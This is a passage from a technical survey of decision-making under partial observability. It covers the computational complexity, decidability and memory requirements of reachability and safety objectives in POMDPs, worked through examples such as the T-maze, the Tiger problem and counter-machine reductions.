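The construction is also harder to apply to teams whose members see different things. Reif and Peterson extend it to teams whose members can be ranked so that each one sees everything the next one sees, but each level of the ranking adds a further exponential to the complexity. Without such a ranking, the question can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

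Even with a single agent, the construction finds only sure wins. Suppose an opponent hides a coin in one hand, the agent guesses which, and after a wrong guess the opponent hides it again. If the agent's policy is deterministic, an opponent who knows it can always use the other hand. If the agent guesses at random, each guess succeeds with probability ½, so the agent eventually finds the coin with probability 1 (an almost-sure win). The 2007 paper has an equivalent example and gives a separate, more complicated algorithm for almost-sure wins.

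### Supports in a T-maze

In a POMDP, random outcomes replace the opponent's choices, and the set K is the belief support. The belief-support MDP has these supports as its states. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) include a transition from one support to another under an action whenever some observation produces that update, and they give all such transitions equal probability.

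The T-maze, a common test of memory in reinforcement learning, illustrates the use of supports. A coin toss determines whether the goal is in the left or right arm, and a sign in the start cell shows which. The agent then passes through two identical corridor cells to a junction, where it must turn. The wrong arm ends in a pit. In the table, 1L means the agent is in the first corridor cell and the goal is on the left. The last column shows what happens if the sign is blank.

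| Cell | Support after "left" sign | Support after "right" sign | Support after blank sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {0L} | {0R} | {0L, 0R} |
| First corridor cell | {1L} | {1R} | {1L, 1R} |
| Second corridor cell | {2L} | {2R} | {2L, 2R} |
| Junction | {JL} | {JR} | {JL, JR} |

A memoryless policy on observations must act the same way in JL and JR, because the agent sees only "junction" in both. If the agent turns left with probability p, it succeeds with probability p when the goal is on the left and 1 − p when the goal is on the right. The average is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for every p, so randomising does not help. A memoryless policy on supports that turns left at {JL} and right at {JR} always reaches the goal.

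The agent needs only two memory values for this, one for each sign, however long the corridor is. Reif and Peterson also consider policies that depend on the last m positions of a game. In this maze such a policy works only if m is at least 4, because the last m positions must still include the one with the sign when the agent reaches the junction. Each extra corridor cell raises this minimum by one.

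Supports lose their advantage if the sign is unreliable. If the sign is right 85% of the time, the support at the junction is {JL, JR} whatever the sign shows. The success probability of a policy on supports then falls back to ½, while an agent that tracks its belief can follow the sign and succeed with probability 0.85.

### Computing the winning supports

The algorithm for almost-sure reach-avoid objectives resembles the one for visible states. We assume that a run never leaves a target or bad state after entering it.

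1. Start with all supports that contain no bad state.
2. In each support, keep only the actions after which every possible next support is still in the collection.
3. For each support, check every state in it separately. If the kept actions offer no path from that state to a target, delete the whole support.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

With a blank sign, either turn at {JL, JR} may lead to the pit, so the algorithm keeps neither action. That support and the three before it then have no path to the goal, so the algorithm removes all four. It keeps the supports in the other two columns. A maze with ten states has 1,023 possible supports, but an agent that can read the sign encounters only ten of them, and an implementation can consider only those.

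In a surviving support, an agent that picks at random among the kept actions reaches a target with probability 1, whatever the true state is. As with visible states, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

Randomising can be necessary if the policy has no memory beyond the support. For example, a stuck door might open only when pushed or only when pulled, and even the right action works just half the time. A failed attempt rules out neither kind of door, so the support stays the same until the door opens. A deterministic policy on supports therefore keeps repeating one action and never opens one of the two kinds. Choosing between push and pull at random opens both kinds with probability 1. Alternating does too, but needs one extra bit of memory.

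Now suppose the robot can only push. Its support still contains both kinds of door, and a push leads either to "open" or back to the same support. The belief-support MDP gives each of these transitions a fixed positive probability, so in that model the robot reaches "open" with probability 1. But a door that opens only by pulling will never open. Step 3 detects this failure because it checks the pull door separately.

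Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, write that it is enough to solve almost-sure reachability in the belief-support MDP. The pushing robot is a counterexample to the reduction as they state it. The reduction can also miss cases where the agent wins, because it counts a support as a target only if all its states are targets. Suppose an agent in q₀ has a fixed chance of moving to the target q₁ at each step, and gets the same signal whether or not it moves. It reaches q₁ with probability 1, but its support remains {q₀, q₁} forever. Step 3 handles this case too, because a path leads from q₀ to q₁.

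### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

As with visible states, the algorithm needs only the graph of possible transitions. It can also ignore the weights in a belief. Suppose a policy wins with probability 1 from some belief. Its success probability is the weighted average of its success probabilities from the states in the support. None of these exceeds 1, so the average can equal 1 only if all of them do. The policy therefore also wins with probability 1 from every other belief with the same support.

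### Why the problem takes exponential time

*On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer, 2008) gives an algorithm for almost-sure reachability in POMDPs. The algorithm searches through all supports, which takes exponential time in the number of states. In their POMDP paper, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that every algorithm for this problem needs exponential time in the worst case, and that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. For MDPs, where the state is visible, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

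The proof in the 2007 paper starts from an alternating Turing machine, a theoretical computer in which one player makes some of the choices, trying to get the machine to accept, and an opponent makes the others. Deciding whether such a machine accepts is EXPTIME-complete if its tape is limited to polynomial length. The proof translates the machine into a game with hidden states that the agent can win exactly when the machine accepts. Such translations often make the agent announce the contents of the tape while the hidden state tracks a single cell. The agent doesn't know which cell, so it has to report all of them correctly. A small game can therefore be used to check a computation with exponentially many configurations.

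The last step replaces the opponent with uniformly random choices. An agent that wins against every opponent also wins against random choices. If an agent can't win against every opponent, some opponent makes it lose with positive probability within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the number of states in the game, and random choices match that opponent's with probability at least (1/n)^(2ⁿ). For n = 10 this is 10⁻¹⁰²⁴, but an almost-sure guarantee excludes any positive probability of failure. The argument requires every loss to happen after finitely many steps, so Chatterjee and colleagues first add a step counter that makes the machine reject when it runs too long. Winning policies can need exponentially many memory values.

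### A small chance of staying safe

Solving the belief-support MDP gives the right answer for almost-sure safety, because the agent has to avoid every possible failure and the supports include them all. It can give the wrong answer when the goal is only a positive probability of staying safe forever. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with an example that has four states and one action. State 0 leads to state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads back to itself or to state 3, which is bad, and state 2 leads only to itself. The agent can distinguish state 3 from the others, but not states 0, 1 and 2 from each other.

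Suppose each branch has probability ½. Half of all runs enter state 2 and stay safe forever, so the probability of safety is ½. In the belief-support MDP, {0} leads to {1, 2}, which leads back to itself or to {3}. If we give the transition to {3} any fixed positive probability, the run eventually takes it, so the probability of safety appears to be 0.

The true probability of moving to {3} isn't fixed. Each safe step makes it less likely that the agent is in state 1, and the risk on the next step falls with it:

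| Safe steps since leaving state 0 | Belief in state 1 | Probability of failure on the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 1/18 |

These risks fall so quickly that the total probability of failure is only ½. The support is {1, 2} in every row, so an analysis based on supports alone cannot detect the decline.

The repair relies on a fact about individual states. If an agent has a positive probability of staying safe forever, some run leads it safely to a state from which a policy could guarantee safety if the agent knew it was there. Otherwise, every state it could reach would carry at least some fixed risk of failure over the next so many steps, and the probability of surviving this risk again and again would be zero. The algorithm therefore has two stages:

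1. Use the subset construction to find the states from which the agent can stay safe with certainty if it knows where it is.
2. Find every state with a path to one of these that passes only through safe states.

In the example, state 2 passes the first stage and state 0 passes the second, even though the agent's actual support is never {2}. In general, the agent follows the path and then assumes it has arrived. From then on, it updates the support it would have if this were true, which may be smaller than its actual support. The assumption is correct with positive probability, which is enough for this objective. The problem is still EXPTIME-complete.

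### Objectives that never end

A Büchi objective requires a run to visit a target infinitely often, and a coBüchi objective requires it to stay in a chosen set from some point on. Parity objectives generalise both by giving each state a number and requiring the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Chatterjee and colleagues give the complexity of each case in a POMDP.

| Objective | With probability 1 | With positive probability |
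|---|---|---|
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | path search in a graph |
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| coBüchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | undecidable | undecidable |

Randomised policies on supports are enough for the three decidable objectives in the middle column. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) showed that these policies are not enough for almost-sure coBüchi and parity objectives. In some POMDPs, a finite-memory policy achieves a coBüchi objective with probability 1 but no policy on supports does. Policies on supports are also not enough for Büchi and coBüchi objectives with positive probability.

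The blind robot shows why a Büchi objective can require unlimited memory. Suppose it returns to the middle cell after every charge and must charge infinitely often. If it slips with probability λ and takes kᵢ steps before the i-th attempt to plug in, every attempt succeeds with probability

$$\prod_{i \ge 1} \left(1 - \lambda^{k_i}\right).$$

Baier and colleagues study an automaton with this behaviour. With λ = 0.2 and three steps before each attempt, the probability of an unbroken series of charges falls below ½ after 87 charges and tends to zero. If the robot instead takes one step before the first attempt, two before the second and so on, the probability that the series never breaks is about 0.76. The robot therefore has to count higher and higher, although its support is {middle, right} throughout.

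The exact slip probability now also matters. Take a schedule with one step before each of the first two attempts, two steps before each of the next four, three before each of the next eight, and so on. Baier and colleagues prove that the product is positive if λ is below ½ and zero otherwise. They use this sensitivity to encode an undecidable question about probability thresholds, and conclude that no algorithm can decide whether a Büchi objective is achievable with positive probability. If we allow only finite-memory policies, all the undecidable cases in the table become decidable in exponential time, according to the 2013 paper.

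Supports become useful again if the agent regularly learns its exact state. When a support contains a single state, the belief gives that state probability 1, so the support determines the belief. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies models in which the agent has a positive probability of learning each state it visits. Belly and colleagues show that under a condition of this kind, the belief-support MDP is enough to decide even almost-sure parity objectives. They also consider a weaker condition, under which the agent learns its exact state infinitely often with probability 1, but possibly after long waits. In one of their examples, which has n + 2 states, the agent cannot learn its state until at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps have passed.

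## Which reachability probabilities can be computed when the state is hidden, 1989 to 2026

An algorithm can decide whether an agent in a POMDP can reach a target with probability 1, because it only has to search the belief supports. If the agent cannot, no algorithm can tell in general whether the best achievable probability is, for example, 0.9 or 0.1. Fijalkow and colleagues trace this result to a 1989 paper by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, which implies that no algorithm can separate POMDPs whose best achievable probability is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3, even if any answer is allowed for values in between. In 1999 and 2003, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Condon worked out the consequences for planning.

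*Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) states that, for every ε between 0 and ½, no algorithm can separate the models in which some policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε from those in which no policy succeeds with probability above ε. A program that always answers ½ is therefore within ½ of the highest success probability any policy can achieve, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. This is true even for blind agents, whose deterministic policies are just sequences of actions.

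### How a blind agent can simulate a computer

The proof uses a machine with two counters and a program that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether it is zero. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine ever halts. The proof turns any such machine into a POMDP in which a blind agent does well exactly when the machine halts. The version below is simplified.

The agent's actions are letters. The agent has to spell out a complete run of the machine, from start to halt, and write each counter value as a row of x's, so that five becomes xxxxx. The hidden state changes with every letter, and finitely many states are enough to check that the instructions follow the program and that a counter is empty when it should be. Without randomness, checking that the agent has copied a long row of x's correctly from one step of the run to the next would require counting arbitrarily high, which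 finitely many states can't do, so this check uses random transitions.

Suppose a counter should keep its value, and the agent writes m letters and then n. Before the run begins, a hidden coin toss selects one of two tests:

- The "yes" test survives each of the m + n letters with probability 1/10.
- The "no" test picks one of the two rows at random and survives each letter in it with probability 1/100.

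Their chances of surviving the comparison are

$$10^{-(m+n)} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100^{-m} + 100^{-n}\right).$$

If m and n are both 2, each test survives with probability 10⁻⁴. If the agent writes two letters and then three, the "yes" test survives with probability 10⁻⁵ and the "no" test with probability 5.05 × 10⁻⁵. Any difference between m and n makes the "no" test at least 5.05 times as likely to survive as the "yes" test. The selected test must survive every comparison in the run, so these probabilities multiply. Both tests are therefore equally likely to survive a correct run, but a single copying error makes the "no" test at least 5.05 times as likely to survive.

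Usually the selected test does not survive, and the agent has to spell out a run again, with a new coin toss. If the "yes" test survives, the agent reaches the target. The second time the "no" test survives, the agent enters a dead end. When the machine halts, the agent can repeat the correct run forever, so each surviving test is "yes" with probability ½ and the agent reaches the target with probability ¾. When the machine never halts, every completed run contains an error, so each surviving test is "yes" with probability at most 1/6.05 and the agent reaches the target with probability at most about 0.30. An algorithm that could separate values above 2/3 from values below 1/3 would therefore decide whether the machine halts.

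The agent needs enough memory to store the correct run, which may be very long. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that finite memory always suffices to come within ε of the reachability value, because the agent can follow a nearly optimal policy for k steps, with k large enough, and then act arbitrarily. But no algorithm can compute a sufficient k, or a bound on the memory, from the model and ε. Otherwise it could approximate the value by trying every plan of length k, and no algorithm can do that.

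Searching longer and longer plans still gives lower bounds that converge to the value, but general POMDPs lack a matching upper bound that decreases to it.

### Probabilities arbitrarily close to 1

Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that limit-sure reachability is undecidable too. The proof can start from a result in Azaria Paz's 1971 book that no algorithm can decide whether some sequence of actions gives a blind agent more than a given probability of success, such as ½.

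Let x be the probability that a given sequence succeeds. We build a larger task in which a hidden fair coin toss first puts the agent in a good branch or a bad one. The agent then performs the sequence n times. In the good branch, it reaches the target if all n attempts succeed. In the bad branch, it enters a dead end if all n attempts fail. Otherwise a new round begins. The agent's probability of eventually reaching the target is

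$$\frac{x^n}{x^n + (1-x)^n}.$$

For x = 0.6, this probability is 0.6 with one attempt per round and about 0.98 with ten, and it tends to 1 as n grows. If x is at most ½, it never exceeds ½. The larger task is therefore limit-sure exactly when some sequence succeeds with probability above ½, and no algorithm can decide whether such a sequence exists.

Increasing x from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the reachability value from ½ to 1. Limit-sure reachability can therefore depend on the exact probabilities, unlike almost-sure reachability.

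### Deadlines and discounting

The simulation works only if the agent has unlimited time. With a deadline of n steps, an algorithm can examine every possible sequence of actions and observations. Deciding whether the agent can earn a given total reward by the deadline is PSPACE-complete, which makes the problem hard but computable.

Discounting limits how far ahead a planner must look. If the agent earns 1 on reaching the target, everything after step n adds at most γⁿ to the discounted value. With γ = 0.99, a search to step 459 therefore gives the value to within 0.01. Two of the most successful planning algorithms for POMDPs, point-based value iteration and heuristic search value iteration, rely on discounting for their error guarantees. These guarantees do not apply to the reachability value. The discounted value rises towards the reachability value as γ approaches 1, but no algorithm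 can compute how close to 1 γ must be to bring the two within a given error.

### Why safety values are easier

An algorithm can approximate the maximum probability of staying safe (the safety value) in every POMDP, although the problem looks like reachability with success and failure exchanged. Giro gave an algorithm for blind agents in *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010), and Bertrand and colleagues gave one for agents that receive observations. Whether the safety value is at least a given threshold remains undecidable, because no approximation settles the case in which the two are equal.

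The highest probability with which an agent can stay safe for n steps is an easy upper bound on the probability that it can stay safe forever, and it decreases to the safety value as n grows. For a lower bound, the algorithm has to detect when the agent is nearly out of danger. Bertrand and colleagues look for beliefs that assign probability at least 1 − ε to a set of states from which the agent could stay safe with certainty if it knew the state was in that set. The subset construction finds all such sets in advance. Treating these beliefs as completely safe causes an error of at most ε.

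In the four-state example with the falling risk of failure, the agent is either in state 2, which is safe forever, or in state 1, which is not. With ε = 1/8, the algorithm can stop after four safe steps, when the belief in state 1 has fallen to 1/9. By then, the run has failed with probability 7/16, so the safety value is at most 9/16. It is at least 9/16 × 8/9 = ½, which is the exact value. With a smaller ε, the algorithm stops later and the upper bound is closer to ½.

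This works in general because an agent cannot stay undecided forever. Take a belief that does not meet the condition, and ignore every state whose probability is below ε/n, where n is the number of states. The states that are left have total probability at least 1 − ε, so the agent can't be certain of staying safe from all of them. Bertrand and colleagues show that, whatever it does, it then fails within 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps with probability at least

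$$\beta = (1-\varepsilon)\,\min\{\nu,\ \varepsilon/n\}^{\,2^{n+1}},$$

where ν is the smallest positive transition probability in the model. An agent that faces this risk again and again eventually fails, so with probability 1 every run either fails or arrives at a nearly safe belief. For the four-state example, the formula gives a β of about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The proof therefore guarantees that the algorithm stops, but not that it stops soon.

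Reachability has no such risk, because an agent that has not yet reached the target can wait, or repeat a procedure that usually achieves nothing, without coming any closer to failure. The agent that spells out runs of the counter machine does this, and no algorithm can determine in general whether it will succeed.

The difference also affects memory. A nearly optimal safety policy can follow a plan until the belief is nearly safe, then track a support. An algorithm can compute how much memory this takes. For blind agents, Giro uses a finite sequence of actions followed by a loop of at most 2ⁿ actions. An exactly optimal safety policy always exists and needs only the current belief, but storing that belief exactly may take infinite memory.

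### What model checkers compute

The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute a lower and an upper bound on the reachability value of a POMDP. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, both tools use finite approximations of the MDP whose states are beliefs. They either place beliefs on a grid or stop exploring early and use bounds for the unexplored beliefs. Both bounds are correct, but they need not converge to the value.

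Exploring more steps does not always tighten an upper bound. Suppose a hidden switch is on the left with probability 0.9, and the agent has one chance to name its side. Each step of waiting moves the switch to the other side with probability 0.1. The belief in "left" falls from 0.9 to 0.82 after one step and to 0.756 after two, and it tends to ½. The agent should therefore answer at once, and the value is 0.9. Now suppose a program explores n steps of waiting and bounds the value of the last belief by the value for an agent that can see the switch, which is 1. Waiting n steps then appears to guarantee a correct answer, so the upper bound stays at 1 however large n is.

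A better bound for the last belief would solve this example. But no refinement method can make the bounds meet in every POMDP, because that method would be the approximation algorithm that cannot exist. The bounds can be guaranteed to meet only if the model is restricted.

### States that a signal sometimes announces

One such restriction defines revealing POMDPs, in which each time a run enters a state, a signal has a positive probability of identifying it. The blind robot's task becomes revealing if a beacon identifies the current state in one step out of ten, on average. The robot can then step right until the beacon identifies the right cell, and plug in. It charges with probability 1, whereas without the beacon it could only get arbitrarily close to that probability.

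*Revealing POMDPs* proves that a revealing POMDP always has an optimal policy, so limit-sure and almost-sure reachability coincide, and that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value in exponential time. The proof first changes the objective slightly so that the agent must reach the target and know that it is there. An action is reliable if taking it does not lower the value on average. An agent that chooses at random among reliable actions has at least some probability q of learning, within some number n of steps, either that it has reached the target or that the target is out of reach. The probability that it has learned neither after k periods of n steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ. Little can change after enough periods, so the algorithm can solve a problem with a finite horizon instead.

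The announcements have to be completely reliable. A sensor that is right 99.9% of the time does not make a model revealing, because its reports never rule out any state. Adding rare announcements to a model that lacks them can also change the probability of success. If the agent with the hidden switch had a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it at each step, it could wait until it did and succeed with probability 1 instead of 0.9. Belly and colleagues propose reading revelation as an optimistic interpretation of any POMDP. The switch example shows that this interpretation can considerably overestimate the probability of success even when announcements are very rare.

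### A fixed but unknown environment

Sometimes the agent sees the state but does not know a fixed fact about its surroundings, such as how slippery the floor is. A multiple-environment MDP describes this with finitely many MDPs that have the same states and actions, and the agent does not know which of them is the real environment. Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur introduced this model in 2014. Most work on it is about finding a policy that performs well in every environment. If we instead give each environment a prior probability, we get a POMDP whose hidden part never changes. Such models have uses in conservation biology and medical decision-making.

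The Tiger problem, a standard POMDP example popularised by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra in 1998, has two equally likely environments, with a tiger behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The agent can open a door or listen, which reports the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. In the episodic version, opening a door ends the task, and the goal is to open the door without the tiger.

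By Bayes' rule, two contradictory reports cancel out, so only the lead of one side over the other matters. If one side leads by k reports, the probability that the tiger is there is

$$\frac{0.85^k}{0.85^k + 0.15^k}.$$

The table shows what happens if the agent listens until one side leads by k and then opens the other door. The memory stores the lead before the latest report.

| Lead required | Probability of success | Average number of reports | Memory values |
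|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 8 | above 0.999999 | 11.4 | 15 |

As with the blind robot's plug, the reachability value is 1 but no policy attains it, because any finite number of reports could all be misleading. The memory the agent needs grows slowly, because each report added to the lead multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

Raskin and Sankur's analysis of two environments explains why the value is easy to find. In some parts of a model, the agent can stay forever, whichever environment is real. If some action there has different outcome probabilities in the two environments, the agent can repeat it until it is almost certain which environment it is in. If no action does, the agent learns nothing by staying, and only the ways of leaving matter. Listening to the tiger is an informative action, so the value is the same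 as if the agent were told where the tiger was.

### Known states that stay known

Fijalkow and colleagues extend this analysis to a larger class. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation determine the next state. Transitions may still be random, but the observation must reveal the outcome to anyone who knew the previous state. An agent that knows the state once will therefore always know it, and a belief support can never grow. The class includes every multiple-environment MDP with a prior, and hence the episodic Tiger problem.

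The blind robot is outside the class because a step from the middle cell may or may not succeed, and the observation is the same either way. A wheel sensor that always reported correctly whether the robot had moved would bring the stepping part of the task into the class. The POMDP that simulates a counter machine is also outside the class because it relies on hidden coin tosses that make a known state uncertain again.

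For this class, an algorithm can approximate the reachability value to any precision. It builds a tree of the beliefs that different actions and observations produce, and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value. In an ordinary tree, the bounds may never meet, because a run can stay among the same supports forever. The algorithm therefore treats three situations specially:

- **Split.** If the agent can stay among certain supports and learn which of several groups of states it is in, the algorithm replaces the belief with one belief per group. The value is the average of the values for these beliefs, weighted by the probability of each group.
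- **Exit.** If the agent can stay but learns nothing by doing so, it can reach only finitely many beliefs there. The algorithm compares all the ways of leaving and takes the best.
- **Cut.** If a state's probability falls below ε/(2n), where n is the number of states, the algorithm removes the state from the belief.

Cuts are needed because evidence against a state can accumulate without ever ruling it out. Suppose a warning light flashes with probability ½ at each step if a machine is faulty, and never flashes otherwise. If the initial belief in a fault is ½, ten steps without a flash lower it to 1/1,025, but further steps without a flash never lower it to zero. Since supports never grow, the algorithm makes fewer than n cuts on any branch of the tree, and their total error is below ε/2. In a general POMDP, a later transition could bring a removed state back into the support, so the algorithm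 might have to cut it repeatedly, and the errors could add up.

The guarantee is theoretical. The proof bounds the depth of the tree by a double exponential in the size of the model, and the running time by a triple exponential. Fijalkow and colleagues do not know whether the problem requires this much time.

Two simpler cases reduce to a finite MDP. If transitions and observations are deterministic and only the initial state is uncertain, the agent can have only finitely many beliefs. If the agent sees each state after a fixed delay of d steps, it needs to remember only the last state it saw and the d actions it has taken since.

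*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) covers another class of models, in which, however the agent acts, its belief eventually has a good chance of being close to a fixed belief that does not depend on where it started. An algorithm can approximate the best long-run average reward in these models, although computing it exactly remains undecidable. Reachability can be expressed as such a reward if the agent earns 1 at every step after reaching the target. But a task with an inescapable target and an inescapable dead end falls outside this class, because an agent that starts in one never comes to hold the same belief as an agent that starts in the other.

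## When a policy without memory is enough, 1994 to 2026

Two papers from 1994 examined how well an agent in a POMDP can do with a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation. Michael Littman's *Memoryless policies: Theoretical limitations and practical results* proved that deciding whether a deterministic memoryless policy can achieve a given level of performance is NP-complete. *Learning without state-estimation in partially observable Markovian decision processes*, by Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan, showed that a randomised memoryless policy can do much better than any deterministic one.

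### Randomising when two states look alike

*What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) gives an example of why randomising helps. An agent starts at random in one of the four outer cells of a five-cell line and must reach the middle cell. It sees how far away the middle is, but not on which side. Each attempt to move left or right succeeds with probability ½.

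| Policy | Probability of reaching the middle | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, memoryless | ½ at best | infinite |
| Left or right with probability ½ each, memoryless | 1 | 10 |
| Deterministic, with memory | 1 | about 4.74 |
| Positional, if the agent sees its cell | 1 | 3 |

A deterministic memoryless policy always moves the same way from the two cells next to the middle, so it fails on one side. A random choice is wrong half the time, but the agent can try again. With memory, the agent can also learn from its moves. If it steps right and its distance from the middle grows from one cell to two, it must be to the right of the middle. Konsta and colleagues give an average of 4 steps for the last row, but that covers only the two end cells. The average over all four starting cells is 3.

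Randomising did not help in the T-maze, where the agent had only one chance to turn. Many tasks, however, allow retries. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016) cites several studies in which randomised memoryless policies came close to the optimum. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes an algorithm by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan that finds a locally optimal randomised policy, one that small changes cannot improve, but notes that finding the global optimum is still NP-hard.

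### Waiting before committing

Randomising can also help when a mistake is final, if the agent only has to wait long enough before it acts. The plug-in task had this form, and so does the example by Asadi and colleagues on which it was based. A blind agent starts in state s₀ and can wait or commit. Committing fails in s₀ and succeeds in s₁. Suppose waiting in s₀ moves the agent to s₁ with probability ½, and waiting in s₁ keeps it there.

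If the agent commits with probability ε at every step, it succeeds when it moves to s₁ before its first commit, as in the plug-in task. This happens with probability

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)/2}{(1-\varepsilon)/2+\varepsilon} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

An agent that waits n times and then commits succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

| Policy | Memory values | Probability of success | Average steps, including the commit |
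|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait, or commit at once | 1 | 0 | never ends, or 1 |
| Commit with probability 0.1 at each step | 1 | 0.818 | 10 |
| Commit with probability 0.01 at each step | 1 | 0.980 | 100 |
| Wait three times, then commit | 4 | 0.875 | 4 |
| Wait six times, then commit | 7 | 0.984 | 7 |
| Commit on seeing s₁ (visible state) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The randomised policy saves memory but takes more time. An agent with a counter needs 20 waits and 21 memory values to bring the probability of failure below one in a million. A memoryless agent needs an ε of about one in two million for the same bound, so it takes about two million steps on average.

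### How much memory a guarantee needs

Chatterjee and colleagues gave tight bounds on how much memory an agent needs in the worst case, as a function of the number of states. That amount is always enough, and some POMDPs require it.

| Objective | Randomised policy | Deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with positive probability | none | linear |
| Reach a target with probability 1 | exponential | exponential |
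| Stay safe with positive probability | exponential | exponential |
| Stay safe with probability 1 | exponential | exponential |

The first row contains the only case in which a memoryless policy always suffices, because uniformly random actions can follow any path to the target. Without loops, such a path has at most n − 1 transitions, where n is the number of states. If the agent has k actions and every possible transition has probability at least δ, random actions reach the target with probability at least

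$$\left(\frac{\delta}{k}\right)^{n-1} > 0.$$

This guarantee can be very weak. If a blind agent must enter a 20-digit binary code and any error is fatal, random actions succeed with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A deterministic policy that stores the code always succeeds, but it must keep track of its place in the code, which is why deterministic policies need linear memory.

The exponential bound for reachability comes from loops of different prime lengths. For example, three loops might have two, three and five states. The first step puts a blind agent in the first state of a randomly chosen loop. The action "tick" moves it to the next state of its loop. The action "stop" takes it to the target from the last state of a loop and is fatal anywhere else. The agent does not know which loop it is in, so it can stop safely only when it would be in the last state whichever loop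 it is in. This first happens after 30 steps, because 30 is the smallest positive number divisible by 2, 3 and 5.

A policy with fewer than 30 memory values cannot reach the target with probability 1. As long as the agent keeps ticking, its memory follows a fixed sequence, and every value in that sequence appears before step 30. Stopping early is fatal in at least one loop, so the policy must give "stop" probability 0 at each of those values, and it therefore never stops. With the eight primes up to 19, the loops have only 77 states in total, but the agent needs at least 9,699,690 memory values.

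A small random chance of stopping helped in the wait-or-commit example because it could make the wait long enough, but here the wait must be exactly the right length. The agent would stop at an almost random point in its loop, so with the three loops above it would succeed with probability at most about 0.34.

For safety, Chatterjee and colleagues add a visible start state, to which the agent returns with probability ½ after each ordinary move in a loop. With loops of two and three states, action a is fatal at the end of the first loop, action b is fatal at the end of the second, and "reset" is fatal except at the end of either. The agent can safely play b at steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a at step 3. At step 6, either action could be fatal, so the agent must reset and return to the start. A policy with too little memory to recognise this step faces at least some fixed risk of failure on every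 visit to the start. A surviving agent keeps returning there, so it eventually fails with probability 1. An agent can therefore need exponential memory to stay safe forever with positive probability.

### Searching for a policy of a given size

Designers often want a small controller even if a larger one would do better. We can fix the number of memory values and ask whether any policy of that size is good enough. We can reduce this question to the memoryless case by making the memory part of the state, a method that *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) traces to Littman. For example, a POMDP with 100 states and a policy with three memory values become a POMDP with 300 states, in which the agent sees both the observation and the memory value.

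The table compares the complexity of the search with and without a limit on memory, as Asadi and colleagues report it.

| Question | Any policy | Policy with fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the target almost surely? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Can it reach the target limit-surely? | undecidable | NP-complete |
| Can it reach the target with at least a given probability? | undecidable | ETR-complete |

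Krishnendu Chatterjee, Martin Chmelík and Jessica Davies (2016) proved the first result in the last column, and Asadi and colleagues proved the second. Both still hold if the memory limit grows polynomially with the model. A negative answer rules out only policies within the limit. In the example with three loops, a search limited to 29 memory values finds no almost-sure policy, although one exists with 31.

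Almost-sure reachability is in NP because a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The solution consists of a memory update rule and a set of allowed actions for each combination of observation and memory value. It doesn't need to include action probabilities, because if some policy works, so does one that picks uniformly from the actions that policy uses. To check the solution, we verify that every state the agent can reach still has a path to the target.

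The problem is NP-hard even when memory would not help. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024), in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, turn a logical formula into a task in which one clause of the formula is picked at random and hidden from the agent. The agent then declares each variable true or false, and it succeeds if its declarations satisfy the hidden clause. It sees only which variable comes next, so it learns nothing about the clause. If its declarations satisfy b of the n clauses, it succeeds with probability b/n. For example, any choice of truth values satisfies exactly three of the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", so the best probability is ¾. An algorithm that could distinguish a best probability of 1 from one of 1 − 1/n would decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

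The third question leads to the existential theory of the reals, or ETR, which asks whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Take the wait-or-commit example, and let v₀ and v₁ be the probabilities of success from s₀ and s₁. A memoryless policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.98 exists if some ε above 0 satisfies

$$v_0=(1-\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac12v_0+\tfrac12v_1\right),\qquad v_1=(1-\varepsilon)v_1+\varepsilon,\qquad v_0\ge 0.98.$$

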